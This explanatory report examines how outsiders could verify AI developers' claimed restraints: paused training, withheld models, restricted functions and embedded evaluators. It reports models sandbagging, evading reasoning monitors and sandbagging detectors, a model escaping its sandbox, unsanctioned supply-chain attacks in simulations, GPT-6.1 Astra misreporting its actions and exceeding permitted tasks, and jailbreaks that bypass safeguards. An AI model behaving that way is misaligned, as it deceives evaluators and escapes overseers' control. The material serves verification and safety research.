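# Verifying that an AI developer is holding back capabilities it has

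## What developers hold back and what an outsider would have to check

Companies that build the most capable AI systems sometimes choose not to train, use or release something they could. A company may keep a finished model to itself, offer some functions only to chosen customers, or delay a training run. Verification means giving outsiders a way to check a company's claim that it is holding something back. The methods come from auditing, computer security and arms control, and many are still proposals or small demonstrations.

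On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced several restraints in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability so far) before using it in research on making later models more capable. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an essay the same day. According to a summary in The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September,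 at a real competitive disadvantage, and often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

A critic of Anthropic asked in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* how anyone outside the company would know that the pause happened. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work that justifies the delay is complete. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished one round of training and would use the time and computing power for the next step of its ordinary cycle. In that case, the dates could be accurate and the company would still have given up very little. Another reader answered that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle.

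In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. The letter covers more than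 verification, but a company can't safely slow down in step with its rivals unless it can tell whether they are slowing down too.

### From training to release

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer sets the weights through training. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that Anthropic delayed, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and software adjusts the weights after its errors. Later stages shape how the model uses what it has learned. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through feedback or rewards. The LessWrong reader's doubt is reasonable because a developer can delay pretraining and continue these later stages on models it already has.

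Training an AI model takes compute, the work done by specialised chips. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Running a trained model, or inference, also takes compute, but a single copy needs far fewer chips than the training run did.

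Before release, the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Staff may already be using it in their own work, which is called internal deployment. The model is released when customers get access, usually over the internet, with the weights still on machines the developer controls.

A developer can show restraint at any of these points, and internal deployment matters as much as release. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes how the company's engineers went from pasting short chatbot snippets into their files to using agents that wrote and edited whole files. Fortune (2026), citing that account, reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These are the company's own figures, but if they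 are even roughly right, a developer that withholds a model from customers may still be using it to build the next one.

### Five kinds of restraint

The oldest way to hold back a capability is to not release the model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the complete version as too dangerous, then released it in stages over the rest of the year, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. A developer can also release a model and reserve one function for selected users. It might, for example, train the public version to refuse requests for working attack code and lift the refusal for security teams it has vetted. Limits on internal use are newer. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, staff may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable.

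Other restraints apply to inputs such as compute. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where a developer tests a model (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A developer could also cap a training run in advance, for instance at an agreed amount of compute. A company can also reserve a resource for one purpose and deny it to others. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier to keep capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It did this because it was short of compute, not for safety. But it was weighing a voluntary slowdown in the same week, and an outsider who saw only idle training clusters or closed sign-ups would have had trouble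 telling whether the cause was caution or a shortage of compute.

### Four facts behind any claim

Each of these restraints comes with a claim, and an outsider can break the claim into four facts to check:

1. The capability exists, or the developer could soon have it.
2. The developer does not use it beyond what the restraint permits.
3. There is no undeclared copy of the model, and no undeclared site where someone could train or run it.
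4. The restraint lasts until the developer has met its release condition, meaning whatever it must show, and to whom, before it lifts the restraint.

An outsider would have to check that the capability exists, because a company gives up nothing by withholding what it does not have, and it may gain a reputation for both power and caution. The Tech Trenches critic pointed out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches and financing events, but conceded that he could not prove anyone had timed them. For a paused training run, the outsider would have to check that the developer was ready to start, meaning that it had the chips, data and staff in November and left them idle or used them for something else. The developer can settle these questions by letting someone test the model, or by showing the reserved chips and the finished plans for the run.

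Limits on use and the absence of hidden copies are harder to establish, because both are claims that something did not happen. Confirming such a claim takes the whole record, though a single log entry can refute it. Suppose an inspector gets a list of every job that ran on a company's chips during a waiting period and examines 300 of them at random. If one job in a hundred broke the rule, the chance that the inspector finds no violations is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If one job in ten thousand broke it, the chance is about 97%. A rare violation can still matter a great deal, since a single job could be a long research task for a very capable model. The inspector also needs a rule for deciding which jobs were allowed. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its wait, and the same critic objected that the company itself decides what counts as that work and what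 counts as capabilities research.

The arithmetic also assumes that the list is complete. A job run at an unlisted site cannot appear in a sample of any size. This makes hidden copies and sites the hardest of the four facts to check. Weights are a file, and copying them doesn't change the original. Large training runs are easier to find because they need big clusters of chips in data centres, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives as one of the main reasons for checking compute rather than data or algorithms. The Board also notes that a developer can avoid a scheme based on chip location or shipment tracing by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A model can also leak without the developer's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, and according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the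 announcement.

A restraint that is real on the day of an inspection may be gone a month later. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but it dropped that promise in 2026. PC Gamer quoted the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be correct, but it is also a reason to expect developers to drop other promises under the same pressure. Anthropic will extend the November delay past January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but an outsider cannot observe whether it is satisfied. A condition such as passing a named test with a published pass mark would be easier to check.

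### How much an outsider has to take on trust

Evidence for these facts comes in roughly four grades. The weakest is the company's own statement, which an outsider has to take entirely on trust. Even so, some false statements would have worse consequences for the company than others. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in October, in the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors there that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A false statement in that filing carries legal risk, which is why even the Tech Trenches critic believed that Anthropic had moved something, though he added that the dates were still Anthropic's own.

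A published measurement is somewhat better, because others can compare it with later figures and notice inconsistencies. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and has proposed using the score as a basis for capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. An outsider has to trust that the company ran the measurement honestly and on the right model.

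An outside assessor's report lets readers place part of their trust in the assessor instead of the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Tech Trenches post gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the public version therefore rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and on Anthropic having shown METR the right material. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing, employee-like access,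 the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

Technical proof requires the least trust in people. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, describes a method in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and shares the result. The other party can then confirm that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have together demonstrated a version of this. Such a proof can establish that a declared computation took place as described, but it doesn't cover undeclared computers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that the amount, allocation and location of compute can be verified now or in the near future, but that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. For now, an outsider will depend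 on testers to learn what a withheld model can do, though technical evidence may work better for establishing where the chips are and how heavily they are used.

### Who is checking

How much evidence is enough depends on who wants it. Members of the public can't see a company's records and have little time to study them, so they need a plain finding from someone they have reason to believe. As customers, they have narrower questions, such as which model is answering them and whether the company keeps a copy of their data. Harack expects technical verification to help with both.

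Rival developers care mostly about equal treatment. Harack argues that industry-wide safety rules need robust evidence of compliance, so that no company can gain an advantage by secretly breaking them. Rivals also need that evidence quickly. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so an annual audit would come too late. But a developer has more reason to hide its methods from rivals than from almost anyone else, so rivals will usually have to rely on an intermediary or on a proof that reveals only whether the developer is complying.

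Investors want to know what restraint costs and how long it will last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read the October filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. He also thought the filing made it clear that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down further unless the whole industry did. An investor who accepts this reading has reason to ask whether a longer delay would last. The share price is a poor guide because, although ABC News reported a 15.9% rise on the day of Amodei's essay, an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy.

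A developer's own government can order it to produce records and punish it for lying. The government may also want restraints that the developer did not choose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. Checking compliance with such an order requires information about who the users are, which the public doesn't need to see and users may not want to give.

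Other states are in the weakest position. They cannot compel the company, and its government may be helping it hide something, so they can put little trust in the company's statements or in a report by an assessor from the same country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found hardware checks particularly attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor they all trust. Harack points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a piece of code in advance and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result. The same technique can be used to check a company's promise or an agreement between states, but it has to withstand a much stronger opponent when states are involved. Harack thinks that confidential computing, the chip feature on which present demonstrations rely, is probably good enough for commercial models. It was not designed to withstand a great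 power, and he would not bet on it against the United States or China.

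## Testing what a withheld model can do and who can reach it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. An outsider who doubts such a claim has to test the model, and nobody can test a withheld model without its developer's help. The British government's AI Security Institute reported tests it ran while the model was still closed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic has since widened access to models of this class, but in April 2026 most people had to rely on tests like these to judge whether the danger was real.

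### How an outside test works

Evaluators first need access to the withheld model. The developer can either connect them to a copy on its own servers, much as it would connect a customer, or give them the weights. Developers have good reason to prefer the connection, because it lets them avoid sharing the weights. But evaluators who work through a connection can't look inside the model or retrain it unless the developer arranges that too.

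Evaluators also need time, and they often get little. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

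The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They write instructions, supply tools, and decide how much text the model may produce on each attempt. The AI Security Institute explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt on the longest tasks. Performance was still rising at that limit, and the institute expected it to rise further with more tokens, so the scores are a minimum for what the model could do.

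A model that refuses to attack anything will score zero on a hacking test, whatever its ability, so the developer has to switch off the safeguards or supply the version with the fewest. The result then describes a version most customers never get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its results on Astra's hacking ability came from the access level planned for vetted security work, not from the default version.

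The AI Security Institute scored Mythos Preview on two kinds of task. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so there is a definite right answer. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack strings many steps together, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours.

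Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps as well as complete attacks is useful because two models that never finish can still differ widely in how many steps they complete.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so 3 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had finished before.

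The last step is the report, whose value depends on how much it discloses. NPR found that the field has no common rules for what evaluators must publish. Developers' own summaries often include little about the methods behind the results. The AI Security Institute disclosed the number of attempts, the token budget and the ways in which its test networks were easier to attack than real ones. The networks had no active defenders and fewer defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In April the model also failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. The institute noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer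 part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### Overstating a capability

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Some of them pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on the question.

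The outside test answers part of this doubt, since a model that takes over a simulated network in three attempts out of ten clearly has the ability. It doesn't show whether Anthropic gave up much by withholding the model. If a rival already sells something similar, the restraint protects the public less than it seems to and costs the company sales. To judge this, an outsider needs results for both models on the same tasks. The AI Security Institute also ran its tests on GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did not finish Cooling Tower either. The May version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5, so Anthropic had a lead in May, though the sceptics may still be right that people overrated it in April.

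A high score can also mislead when the model has seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had got into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. OpenAI ran this version itself and found that Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in separate tests done with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

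An exaggerated claim about what a model can do is fairly easy to expose, because the developer wants the model to succeed. Evaluators can write new tasks, keep them secret until test day, and ask the developer to run the model on them. If the model fails even with the developer's full help, the claim was too strong.

### Understating a capability

A developer may also want a low score, because a high one might trigger expensive safeguards or show that the developer has passed an agreed ceiling. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries might test each other's models to confirm that progress is slow, which would give both sides a reason to score low. The easiest way to get a low score is to test badly, with few tools, a small token budget and only four days. Another way is sandbagging, where the model underperforms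 on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because it reasons that a high score would have bad consequences for it.

Researchers had shown by 2024 that they could make models sandbag on dangerous tasks but perform normally on others. They also developed password-locked models to study the problem. These models are trained to hide an ability unless a certain string appears in the prompt. The researchers know the string, so they can prove that the ability is there and then ask others to find it without the string.

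*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three honest ones. It gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, and it classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models, and the one model it was confident about releasing, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

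Cedar fooled the testers because the first team had trained it to imitate a real, much smaller model whenever the password was missing. Its wrong answers looked like a weak model's mistakes. The testers compared transcripts and tried many prompts, but some honest models improved more than Cedar when the prompt changed.

In a second round, the testers got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. They trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose on the rest of the test. This fully restored Cedar's hidden ability. The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time and partly because honest models sometimes improved too. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. The researchers later tried the method on the other sandbagger, Oak, which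 hid its ability only on a hacking test. Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 points from the password alone.

These false alarms matter less for checking a restraint than they did in the contest, because an outsider can measure what a withheld model can do without deciding whether it was sandbagging. They can briefly retrain a copy on each task and report the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to. The main difficulty for an outsider is that the developer has to let someone else retrain its model. The evaluators also need at least one correct solution, which they may not have for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do.

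The training also has to resemble the test. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail school maths problems only when a line in the prompt announced an external audit. When they retrained one of these models on 50 correct solutions without the audit line, its accuracy with the line present fell from 4% to 1%. Taylor and colleagues had also found that training on one task did not reliably reveal a model that sandbagged only on another.

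Some retraining methods depend on the model's own behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model itself makes, so it can't draw out an ability that the model never shows during training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models built to resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on unrelated tasks. This weakness affects existing tests, because AI companies use reinforcement learning to estimate the dangerous capabilities of new models before release.

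### Looking for signs of sandbagging

Evaluators who can't retrain a model have to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in its answers. One old method from clinical psychology uses multiple-choice tests. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score close to chance, so someone who scores much worse must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. In April 2026, *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one model put about 58% of its answers on options E and F. This pattern is easy to spot, but a more capable model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of an honest weak one.

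Asking the model directly doesn't work well either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models with no known history of sandbagging 11 yes-or-no questions about it. One version of Meta's Llama falsely confessed on 3 questions and a smaller version on 6, though three other models gave no false confessions.

Soopal and colleagues tested what happens when the developer knows how the detector works. Their detector compared answers given with and without the audit line, using features such as length and hedging. At first it scored an AUC of 0.978, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was that high almost entirely because the words "I think" appeared in 53 of 60 sabotaged answers and in none of the normal ones. The researchers removed the phrase from the training examples and retrained the model, then shortened the other telltale phrases and retrained it again.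 The detector's AUC fell to 0.560, while the audit line still lowered the model's accuracy by 40 points. Each retraining took minutes on one machine.

The researchers also tried detectors that read a model's internal activity. These flagged 99% of the examples from honest models that had been through similar training, so they were detecting the retraining rather than the sandbagging. The experiments used models far smaller than a frontier model, and the researchers adapted their attack to only one of the detectors. Even so, a developer with a strong motive would have more money and skill than the researchers did, and would probably know the evaluators' methods from their published work.

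There is some evidence from frontier models too. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write before answering, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform strategically in tests without this monitoring detecting it. These results came largely from experiments in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But evaluators can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence that a model is making a full effort.

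Sandbagging is hard to detect because it means scoring below one's real ability, which the evaluator may not know. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers avoided this problem by using a harmless test on which they could first measure how well the model did. They then told the model that the same kind of question served as a stand-in for a dangerous-capability test, and that a high score would lead to its modification. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without being told this, so a wrong answer now suggested deliberate failure. The method measures a model's readiness to sandbag, but it would not find a secret trigger that a developer had trained into the model for a particular audit.

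### Tying the result to the right model

A dishonest developer could avoid this work by giving the evaluators a weaker model. Confusion can also arise without dishonesty, since the AI Security Institute's April and May results came from two versions that were both called Mythos Preview. A test report therefore has to identify the exact weights tested.

A cryptographic hash lets an evaluator check whether a file of model weights is the same one the developer had earlier. The hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one number in the weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The string doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can publish it on the day it announces that it is withholding a model. An evaluator who tests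 the model months later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could report the hash of one model while running another. Scher and Thiergart, who work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a solution that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden. The chip hashes the weights and the code that runs them, then signs the result with a private key. An inspector compares the signed hash from the test with one from the servers where the model is in use. The hash has to cover the code because the same weights can give very different scores with different instructions. In experiments by Soopal and colleagues, adding one line of text was enough to cause such a difference.

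Nvidia sells this feature as confidential computing, but Harack would not rely on it against the United States or China. In November 2024, it worked on only one chip at a time, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof of this kind was one to four years away. In 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their report raised the same doubt as Harack, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could sign a false result. Until the chips improve, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff and watch the test. Scher and Thiergart thought this was feasible within a year, but that it would be difficult to give inspectors enough access to be sure of the model without exposing the company's secrets.

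Even a perfect match proves only that certain weights, running certain code, got a certain score. The developer may have copies of those weights on other machines, which a hash can't reveal, or a stronger model that it never declared. It can also fine-tune the tested model the next day. The hash would then change, but it would change just as much after a tiny correction as after a month of training in hacking. The developer can even keep the new training in a small add-on file, as Soopal and colleagues did, which leaves the original weights and their hash unchanged. The hash therefore has to cover every file that the developer loads with the model.

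Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-proof record of every change to a model, so that an inspector could check whether the model in use is the tested one with only small alterations. This would suit current practice, since companies often modify a model between outside testing and release. A cheaper check for a released model is to repeat the test through the public interface and compare the scores. To detect an undeclared model, a state could use its intelligence services to look for signs that another state was using something much more capable than it had admitted. Scher and Thiergart concede that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may leave few visible signs. Many of the restraints announced in 2026 were meant to limit those two uses.

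### Who can reach Astra's strongest functions

When a company sells a model but withholds some of its functions, outsiders have to find out whether the public can reach them anyway. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed what it calls the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would give the most advanced functions first to a small group of testers, and later to members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. The public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses but blocks the creation of working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

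A restriction like this first requires OpenAI to know who is behind each account with special access. If the company agreed, an outsider could test the admission process by applying with weak credentials. They could also ask for the list of approved testers, which only OpenAI can supply, and check a sample of them, including whether several people share one account.

Everyone else faces several layers of protection. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers look for signs of misuse while the model works. OpenAI also searches for abuse afterwards and acts against the people responsible. In its own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, Astra still complied with the other 8.5%. If every attempt had an independent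 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not that uniform, and the classifiers should stop some of those that get past the refusals. But the calculation shows why a refusal rate per request can make a model seem safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some tests that account for this by requiring the model to withstand every one of a given number of attacks to pass.

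An outsider would test the whole system through the public interface, with all safeguards on. The tester opens ordinary accounts, sends requests that the restriction should block, varies the wording and the method, and has experts judge whether any answer gives real help. Each account's history matters because OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more from users it flags as higher risk. After fifty suspicious requests, a tester may face a stricter model than a new attacker would. The tester should also run the same requests on a version without safeguards. If the model can't do a task even then, its failure on the public version isn't evidence that the restriction works.

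A single successful bypass shows that a restriction can be circumvented. Digital Watch reports that the AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method that produced prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. When the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government said that safeguards were improving but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Astra's safeguards can probably be bypassed too. OpenAI also expects tighter safeguards to block some legitimate security work, especially in the period after launch.

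### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to reach a blocked function and all fail. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1% per attempt. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to the inspector who examines 300 jobs and finds no violations.

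A success rate of 1%, which that bound still allows, would give an attacker who tries 100 times a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 failed attempts. Automated testing could run that many attempts, but keeping them independent would be hard.

Attempts are usually not independent, because testers reuse methods. If the 300 attempts consist of ten methods tried 30 times each, and each method works either almost every time or almost never, the tester effectively has only ten observations. If all ten methods fail, the upper limit on the share of similar methods that would work is about 26%. That limit doesn't cover methods nobody has thought of, and it becomes out of date when the model or its safeguards change.

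Restricting which customers can use a capability doesn't stop the model from using it without permission, and OpenAI treats the two as separate risks. To test Astra for unauthorised use, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks in a simulated environment where it could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation that used different simulations. In those, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both results can be correct, because the tests put Astra in different situations. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a note to its system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

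### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also reports, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not meet safety standards.

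Outsiders can check part of this restraint. Customers can see which models OpenAI offers, and evaluators could compare the scores of later releases to see whether a similar model had been released under another name. Neither check shows what happens inside the company, because outsiders can only test models that OpenAI has connected to its public interface. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open what standard applies to its own staff. OpenAI says that for Astra models it encrypts the saved weights, monitors all use with tools, and restricts internal use before letting more staff use a model as a coding agent. But outsiders can't confirm that these controls cover GPT-6.1 Astra, or find out whether OpenAI's engineers are using it to build its successor.

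## Evaluators and employees as witnesses inside the company

To find out whether OpenAI's engineers are using GPT-6.1 Astra to build its successor, someone has to read the company's records or talk to the engineers. Most restraints on internal use have to be checked this way, because a company's staff may be running a withheld model on machines that outsiders can't see.

An embedded evaluator or an employee could act as a witness to what the company does with a withheld model. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation and enters with the company's permission. An employee may know more about one project than any evaluator will learn, but has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and depends on the company for a salary and often for shares.

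### How an embedded evaluator works

The evaluator and the company first agree on a specific claim to test, such as that nobody used a certain model for capabilities research during a 14-day waiting period. Because this claim specifies a model, a use and a period, the evaluator can ask for the records that would contradict it. The evaluator would not know what to look for if the company claimed only that it was being careful.

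The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, depending on the needs of each evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. A series of dated checkpoints shows when a model was training and how quickly it improved, so it could expose a run that continued through a pause. Training data shows what the developer was teaching the model. Logs of internal use can show who ran which model and for what task.

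The company writes its own records, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on any one of them. But a large training run leaves traces in many places. The software that assigns chips to jobs records it, its checkpoints take up storage, and engineers discuss it in chat when something breaks. A company that wanted to hide the run would have to alter all these traces consistently, and the staff who maintain the systems might notice. An evaluator can also interview an engineer about what she worked on in a given week and check her answer against the logs.

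Comparing records only works if the evaluator knows which model each record refers to. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR codenames for its unreleased models, and METR understood that the company used different ones internally. The different codenames did little harm to a study of how fast the models were improving. But an evaluator checking whether a company is withholding a model would need the internal names, or better, the hash of each model's weights, to identify that model in the usage logs.

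The company usually reads the evaluator's report before publication and may remove some material. How much the public learns depends on what the company may remove and on whether the evaluator may disclose that material was removed.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the internal data the team saw, including figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

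METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before and how much of the change came from AI, not whether Anthropic was holding back capabilities. But outsiders can't judge a promise to slow down without knowing how fast the company was moving when it made the promise, and METR had access to data on this that no outsider had.

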